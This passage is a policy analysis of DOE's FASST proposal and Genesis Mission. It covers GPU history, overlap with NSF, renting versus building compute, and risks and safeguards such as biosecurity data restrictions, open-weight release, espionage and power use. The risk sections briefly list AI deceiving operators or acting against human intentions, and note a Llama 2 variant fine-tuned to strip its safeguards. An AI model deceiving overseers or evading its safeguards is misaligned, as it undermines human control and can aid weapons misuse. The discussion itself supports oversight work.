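DOE spent more than $457 million in all. The companies generally paid at least 40% of the cost and kept the intellectual property. The clearest result is AMD's MI300A, the chip in El Capitan. It combines a GPU and an ordinary processor in one package, an idea AMD's engineers first worked out during these programmes. Nvidia is a weaker example, because one of its directors said that PathForward had let the company start sooner on technologies it was already considering. The article comes from DOE's own project and quotes companies that had received the money, so it probably presents the programmes favourably. But NVIDIA's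 *Government Projects* confirms that the company did DOE-funded research on energy efficiency, programming and networks.

DOE's most important contribution may be its early funding of work to use GPUs, originally designed to draw graphics, for other calculations. In 2001 a DOE-funded project at Stanford began work that led to Brook, a language for this purpose, according to *Government, University, & Industry Cooperation*, slides by Nvidia's chief scientist (Dally, 2025). *The “Secret Sauce” of Silicon Valley* (Gill, 2025) describes how Ian Buck, who developed Brook, joined Nvidia in 2004 and helped create CUDA, the software that opened its GPUs to general computing. The Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, had paid for several of the earlier steps.

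In a later article, Dally and Hanrahan wrote that government-funded academic research "directly led to" GPU computing. Dally, Keckler and Kirk (2021) say in *Evolution of the Graphics Processing Unit (GPU)* that designers later added 64-bit arithmetic and better resistance to errors to meet the needs of scientific users. Dally has an interest in praising this research, because he took part in it and wants governments to fund more of it, but he also works for Nvidia, which has reason to claim the credit for itself.

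DOE therefore deserves credit for helping to turn GPUs into general-purpose computers and for speeding up some of AMD's designs, though its claim is too broad if it includes tensor cores. This history only modestly supports FASST, because DOE got these results by funding research at universities and companies for far less than $12 billion, and it could do that again without training large models itself.

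### Overlap with the National Science Foundation

At the September 2024 hearing of the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources, Joe Manchin told the witnesses he didn't want to "reinvent the wheel". He asked whether the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law on semiconductors and research, had given NSF money to recreate what DOE already had.

Helena Fu of DOE said that DOE and NSF were complementary. NSF trains people and gives grants to institutions across the country, while DOE assembles large teams for specific problems. When Manchin pressed her, she mentioned the National AI Research Resource, an NSF-led project to give researchers access to computers and data. DOE was contributing to its pilot by keeping Summit running for longer and opening some of its test systems. Manchin suggested that DOE could do more if it got the money instead, but she did not endorse the suggestion.

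Shaun Gleason of Oak Ridge said NSF's role was to give universities and students broad access to AI tools. He said the laboratories offered the most powerful machines and experts who could help visitors use them. Divyansh Kaushik thought NSF focused on basic research without near-term uses, whereas DOE pursued ambitious goals and national security.

Fu's distinction is the most convincing, because a university grant can't easily support a team of 100 people building one model. Kaushik's distinction holds for weapons but not for the rest of DOE, whose Office of Science funds a great deal of basic research. DOE and NSF did overlap somewhat, since both gave outside researchers computing time for AI. The Summit arrangement suggests that they could share the work, but the committee heard this from a DOE official, a DOE laboratory and a supporter of FASST, and nobody from NSF was on the panel.

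The Senate bill would have done little to prevent duplication. It directed DOE to minimise duplication between its own new AI centres, and encouraged partnerships with other agencies, but it did not assign separate tasks to DOE and NSF.

### Should DOE rent or build?

Two groups that supported FASST disagreed about how much of it the government should own. Both answered DOE's request for information on 11 November 2024. The Software and Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024), which represents nearly 400 companies, argued that DOE could not reach the scale it wanted without commercial computing. It said DOE should keep some of its own machines and rent from several cloud providers, with common standards so that it could move its work between them. It added that many leading models were available only in commercial clouds.

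Public Knowledge, an advocacy group for consumers and an open internet, wanted DOE to build public capacity in data, computers and models. In its *Public Comment on Request for Information (RFI) on Frontiers in AI* (2024), the group argued that private firms may neglect research that offers little short-term profit, and that relying on a few of them exposes the public to higher prices and worse service. The group also agreed with DOE that building models would help officials judge companies' models.

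SIIA had the stronger argument on scale, though its members would have profited from the solution it proposed. It cited Rick Stevens's warning that the FASST models could use up DOE's supercomputers, and his estimate that DOE would need capacity for about 200,000 researchers a day. Public Knowledge did not explain how DOE could afford to match the companies at every level. But its worry about dependence was reasonable, and SIIA itself warned against relying on a single supplier.

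SIIA said that the market had historically underdeveloped models for science, and it supported DOE's interest in building them. This is better evidence of a gap than DOE's own statements, because SIIA's members might have been expected to say that they could fill it.

DOE could apply each proposal to part of the programme. It could rent general-purpose models, which several companies sell and often replace, while owning its scientific data, its specialised models and the means to test other developers' models. It would also need its own secure systems for the most sensitive weapons work, though SIIA pointed out that some commercial clouds can handle classified data.

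### What companies now contribute

The Genesis Mission has relied heavily on companies. In February 2026, DOE set up the Genesis Mission Consortium to connect them with public researchers. By October, 11 partners had promised it $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits (Wilkinson 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*). Nvidia pledged $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million. Anthropic and Google also contributed. Large teams applying for DOE's awards had to include a private partner.

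The amount happens to equal one year of funding under the original Senate bill, but DOE can't spend credits on salaries or laboratory equipment. Credits also usually cost companies less than their face value to provide. Still, the pledges count against one of Lockwood's arguments. He had doubted that AI companies would see much reason to work with DOE, but two years later several of the largest were giving it access to their products.

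This arrangement reduces duplication because DOE has less need to train its own general-purpose model when companies offer theirs. The White House also announced automated laboratories that DOE and NSF would fund together, which puts some of their overlapping work into a joint project.

### Are specialised models still worth building?

General-purpose models have improved greatly since Lockwood wrote, and they may take over some work, such as designing proteins, that used to require specialised models. That would support his view of large models and extend it beyond answering questions about text.

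Specialised models could still be useful alongside general ones. If a general model can plan a project and call on a specialised one for precise predictions, better general models could make the specialised ones more useful.

Proteins are a favourable subject for AI companies because scientists have spent decades putting protein structures into public databases, partly with DOE's money, and drug companies will pay for good designs. There is much less public data on how a new alloy behaves next to a fusion plasma, and there are fewer customers for such alloys. Success with proteins would therefore be weak evidence that companies will soon cover the fields DOE said they neglected.

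The laboratories have continued to work on their own models. Oak Ridge teams received computing time in May 2025 to train and test foundation models for science, as AIwire's *Happening Now* noted, and Argonne is developing language models for research through its AuroraGPT project. An award of computing time doesn't show how good the resulting model is. The most useful test would compare the accuracy and cost of a laboratory's model and a current commercial one on the same scientific problems, including some based on unpublished data. If the commercial model did as well in a given field after a little extra training on DOE's data, DOE should adapt commercial models for that field and spend its money on data and experiments.

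## What risks did it raise, and what safeguards were proposed?

People could have used FASST's models to help make weapons, and DOE could have released a dangerous model that it couldn't take back. Foreign governments could have stolen its research. Its computers would also have needed a lot of electricity. The Senate bill would have required DOE to evaluate AI for dangerous abilities, but did not specify what DOE had to do if it found any. Some of the proposed safeguards exist in 2026, including voluntary government testing of companies' models.

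### Why AI for science is not automatically safer

At the September 2024 hearing, Helena Fu of DOE said FASST would train its models on scientific data of known origin, not on the internet. That helps reliability, because anyone who uses a model to help run the electricity grid needs to trust its training data. But accurate data also make a model more useful to someone who wants to do harm. A model that predicts which mutations let a virus evade antibodies could help researchers design a vaccine against future variants, but could also help someone choose mutations for a weapon. NNSA wanted a model trained on the archive of American weapons designs, and such a model would be valuable to a foreign weapons programme for much the same reasons.

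A small model can also be hazardous. Fu told the senators that the computing power used in training was an "imperfect" guide to what a model can do, and suggested looking at its data as well. So the small specialised models that DOE was best placed to build could include some of the most hazardous. The bill also required large foundation models, which would have been hazardous under the bill's own definition.

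Many of the planned models, such as those for battery materials, carried much less risk. The difficulty was deciding which ones needed special treatment.

### Biological data and models

In *Response to DOE RFI on the Frontiers in AI for Science, Security*, Hanke, Hopkins and Cicero (2024) answered DOE's request for information with detailed advice on this. They wrote on behalf of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which studies pandemics and biological weapons.

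They thought scientists should share most biological data openly, and wanted DOE to restrict data only if it met two conditions. It had to concern a pathogen that could cause a pandemic or be modified to cause one, and it had to bear on a dangerous property, such as how easily the pathogen spreads, how it evades immunity or drugs, or how someone could get its DNA past the screening of synthetic DNA orders. Researchers with a legitimate need could apply for access to the restricted data.

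Hanke and colleagues reached this category by working backwards from two outcomes they wanted to prevent: someone recreating a dangerous virus that is extinct or survives only in laboratories, and someone creating a new pathogen that could start a pandemic. DOE would then work out which model abilities would make those outcomes easier to bring about, and which data would give a model those abilities.

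For the models themselves, they proposed four steps:

1. Define the hazardous abilities.
2. Set a measurable threshold for each one, and decide in advance what to do if a model crosses it.
3. Test the model before releasing it.
4. Apply the agreed response, which could range from checking users' identities to stopping development altogether.

The order is important, because a developer who sees the results first may be tempted to choose a threshold that the model passes.

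DOE would also need to test safely. Hanke and colleagues advised against making a dangerous pathogen to test a model's design, and suggested trying comparable designs on a harmless substitute. They wanted DOE to keep detailed results secret, since a record of what a model could do might guide an attacker. They also wanted models tested together with other models and with automated laboratories, which was especially relevant to FASST because it planned to connect its models to robots that carry out experiments.

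The proposal gave no thresholds, and Hanke and colleagues acknowledged that few people are qualified to judge whether a model's advice on biological weapons is accurate, partly because much of the relevant information is classified. Restrictions at DOE also can't remove data that others have already published. But FASST was going to produce a great deal of new data, and data are much easier to restrict before publication.

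### Should DOE release its models?

A developer releases an "open-weight" model by publishing its parameters (weights) so anyone can download, run and modify it. Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, wanted DOE to make FASST's work "public" by default, including its models and ideally their training data. It argued that small businesses and research institutions often can't afford the best commercial models, and that many people examining a model will find faults its developer missed. Public Knowledge also preferred open release but wanted it balanced with security.

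The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on Frontiers in AI for Science, Security, and Technology (FASST) Initiative* (2024) recommended that DOE test models for the risk of misuse and for "technical risks", meaning harm that can occur without a malicious user. DOE would then use the results to decide which parts of a model to publish and how thoroughly to check who was using it.

These proposals conflict over what DOE should do before it knows whether a model is dangerous. Mozilla's preference for release works less well for a model with a dangerous ability than for ordinary software, where a developer can fix faults found later. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight AI, points out that nobody can recall weights after release and that users can bypass a model's safeguards by training it further. Hanke and colleagues described how, after Meta published the weights of its Llama 2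 model, someone produced a version without the safeguards that was significantly more likely to provide information about biological weapons. The example shows that a developer can't rely on built-in refusals, though it doesn't show that the information would have been enough to make a weapon.

DOE asked how to balance openness with national security. Mozilla conceded that the rapid spread of a technology was "a double edged sword", but its answer was mostly about economic competition, and it did not propose a way to identify models that DOE should keep closed.

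The recommendations also overlapped a good deal. Mozilla asked for open access to unclassified data only, and it supported red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. It wanted the open-source community to take part. The Center for AI Policy suggested working with the government's AI Safety Institute and with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, so both wanted people outside DOE to examine its models. DOE could have met most of these requests by testing every model and publishing those without hazardous abilities, probably the majority. This would have caused some delay, but a small one relative to the risks from models of pathogens or nuclear weapons.

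### Espionage at the laboratories

Keeping a model closed only helps if nobody steals it. At the September hearing, John Barrasso of Wyoming, the senior Republican on the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources, accused DOE of failing to take Chinese espionage seriously. He said a 2022 report by Strider Technologies showed that the Chinese Communist Party had targeted more than 160 Chinese nationals working at Los Alamos between 1987 and 2021. According to Barrasso, they then returned to China and helped it develop military technology.

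Barrasso also accused the department of secrecy. Congress had required a study of counterintelligence at the laboratories, and the contractor MITRE delivered an unclassified report in April 2023. He said the Energy Secretary then classified it, reassigned the head of DOE's counterintelligence office without explanation, and refused his request to make the report public.

Barrasso asked Fu why DOE still worked with researchers from the "Seven Sons of National Defense", a group of Chinese universities with military ties. She answered that DOE, as an agency, had no ongoing bilateral cooperation with them, which didn't rule out collaboration between individual scientists. She added that the laboratories screened foreign nationals, used a risk matrix to decide who could work on sensitive technologies, and banned participation in recruitment programmes sponsored by foreign governments.

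Divyansh Kaushik agreed with Barrasso that no researcher paid by American taxpayers should work with the Seven Sons. He warned that Chinese law can require even well-meaning researchers to share what they learn with the state. But he said DOE was ahead of other agencies on security, and he opposed closing the laboratories to foreigners. He noted that only about 20% of the leading AI researchers working in the United States had earned their first degrees there, and cited a former counterintelligence chief's estimate that about one in a thousand Chinese students in the country acted in bad faith. He proposed drawing clearer boundaries between open and secure research, and showing scientists evidence from real cases instead of general warnings.

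The November version of the US Senate bill took a fairly mild approach to foreign access to the laboratories. Its findings state that in fiscal 2023 the laboratories gave about 40,000 foreign citizens, including more than 8,000 from China and Russia, access to premises, information or technology. These figures don't show how many people could reach sensitive work. The bill would have required DOE's counterintelligence office to set a policy for assessing visitors from countries that US intelligence considered a direct threat, and to advise a laboratory when it had concerns about a visitor. The laboratory could have ignored the advice, but DOE would have had to tell Congress every quarter how often laboratories did so.

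This would have put some pressure on the laboratories without banning anyone. However, it did not cover foreign nationals employed by DOE or a laboratory's contractor, even though Barrasso had complained partly about Chinese nationals on the staff. Reviewing visitors also does little against hackers, but the bill separately required DOE to build cybersecurity into all of its AI work.

AI may make the laboratories a more attractive target for theft. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that the three NNSA laboratories are already bringing AI into their research and that DOE's supercomputers can simulate weapons effects at scales unmatched elsewhere. A thief who copied a model trained on such simulations might learn much of what they contained without copying all the simulation data.

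### Electricity and emissions

Senators of both parties worried that the United States would not have enough power for AI. Manchin, who feared "a real calamity", said the country had closed more than 90 gigawatts of coal plants in a decade. PJM, which runs the grid in much of the eastern United States, thought another 40 gigawatts of generation might close in its region by 2030, with only 30 gigawatts of equivalent capacity to replace it.

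Fu replied that data centres' demand was doubling from "a very low base" and that the problem was local. Kaushik also thought the strain was mainly regional, and cited a report that a large data centre in Virginia could wait seven years for a grid connection. DOE was testing AI to speed up permits and looking into putting data centres on federal land.

Most of this demand came from companies. Kaushik said that Oracle had started work on a one-gigawatt data centre, which would use as much power as 50 supercomputers of 20 megawatts each. FASST would have needed new supercomputers, but even several would have added little to the national total.

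Emissions were another risk. DOE planned to make its hardware and models more energy-efficient, which Lockwood called a "half-measure" because emissions also depend on how the local grid generates power. By his rough estimate, a 20-megawatt supercomputer in California causes about the same emissions as a 13-megawatt one in Tennessee or a 9-megawatt one in New Mexico. Oak Ridge, in Tennessee, would have to cut a computer's power use by about a third to match the emissions of the same computer in California. Lockwood wanted DOE to choose cleaner locations and to work with technology companies that had promised to reach net-zero emissions by 2030 or 2040.

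He was right about location, though setting a target is not evidence that a company will meet it. Efficiency still helps with the shortage that worried the senators, because computers that use less power leave more for everyone else. The bill required DOE to report to Congress within a year on the growth of data centres and the risks to energy supply, but not on emissions. Mozilla suggested that DOE publish the energy and water used to train and run its models, and require its cloud suppliers to do the same. That would have cost little and let outsiders check whether the efficiency work was succeeding.

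### The bill's risk programme

The original U.S. Senate bill would have required DOE to run a programme to "evaluate and mitigate" the risks of AI, in consultation with defence, intelligence and commerce officials. DOE would have begun with a taxonomy, or classified list, of risks relevant to its work. The bill named seven abilities that the taxonomy had to include:

- generating classified information
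- helping to generate information about nuclear weapons
- helping to create chemical, biological, nuclear and other threats
- helping to create malware and other cyber threats
- undermining public trust in AI or in national security
- deceiving a human operator or a computer system, or otherwise acting against an operator's goals
- acting with little or no human involvement in ways that conflict with human intentions.

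The November version added two weaknesses: vulnerability to hackers who compromise data, and vulnerability to any other emerging or unforeseen risk that DOE identified.

The sixth and seventh items are notable in a bill about energy research because they cover dangers that AI itself could pose even when its user means no harm. Both versions also required research on alignment, which the bill defined as the effort to make AI systems "behave in line with human intentions", but neither set aside any money for that research.

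Neither version of the bill set a threshold at which DOE had to halt a model, or gave the department power to stop a company's model. DOE could have stopped its own models, and its duty to mitigate risks would have given it a reason to. But the bill left that decision to the same department that had to deliver "best-in-class" models within three years. Outside testers of the kind the Center for AI Policy recommended would have reduced this conflict of interest.

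The bill could have required DOE to set its own thresholds before each test, as Hanke and colleagues proposed, without writing numbers into the law. There was a case for leaving numbers out, since methods for testing AI were changing quickly and Congress would have struggled to keep a threshold up to date. By 2026, bipartisan legislation had gone further by raising the possibility of the government shutting down dangerous AI systems, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026).

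### Which safeguards exist in 2026?

The strongest surviving safeguard is NNSA's testing of AI models. Fu told the senators that NNSA paired data scientists with nuclear and radiological experts for this work. The Department of Energy's *AI* page on national security says NNSA leads this testing for the whole government, and that the department helps coordinate assessments of chemical and biological threats. Defense Daily's *NNSA Teams Up With AI Company on Tool* reported that NNSA has also worked with Anthropic on a tool to detect when an AI model is giving out dangerous knowledge about nuclear weapons.

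In September 2024 DOE was also preparing an agreement to share this expertise with the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute, which has since become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The two now work together through a group, overseen by CAISI, that draws on several departments to test models for national security risks. In May 2026 NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, announced that the centre had expanded its agreements to test companies' models before release. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) names the new partners as Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and quotes an industry group praising the voluntary approach. Voluntary tests can find a dangerous ability, but they do not give the government power to block a release.

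DOE has also built something close to the testbeds in the Senate bill. FedScoop reported that DOE worked with Lawrence Livermore to develop a platform where electricity companies and others can upload AI models and attack them to find weaknesses.

The Genesis Mission has safeguards of its own. Trump's executive order requires DOE to vet outside collaborators and set common cybersecurity standards for them, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *Executive Order Establishes “Genesis Mission” to Accelerate AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*. The mission's models team develops tests of each model's scientific validity and safety, and keeps models in a secure repository, according to a Department of Energy fact sheet. In March, the Department of Energy (2026) presented slides listing teams for "Safety and Security" and "AI Self Improvement". But DOE does not emphasise safety when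 it presents the mission. Its main page, the Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025), covers research challenges, computing and partnerships, and describes no safety programme.

DOE has moved towards Mozilla's position on openness. In August 2026 it launched an initiative to build and release open-weight models for science (Department of Energy, 2026). It promises that, for the first model, Genesis-Science-1, people will approve decisions about safety, security and publication, the system will keep a record of its work, and it will not have blanket access to DOE's computers. These rules are sensible for DOE's own use of the model, but they will not bind anyone who downloads the weights, so the important decision is whether to publish the weights at all. DOE does not appear to have said what test result would stop it from publishing them.
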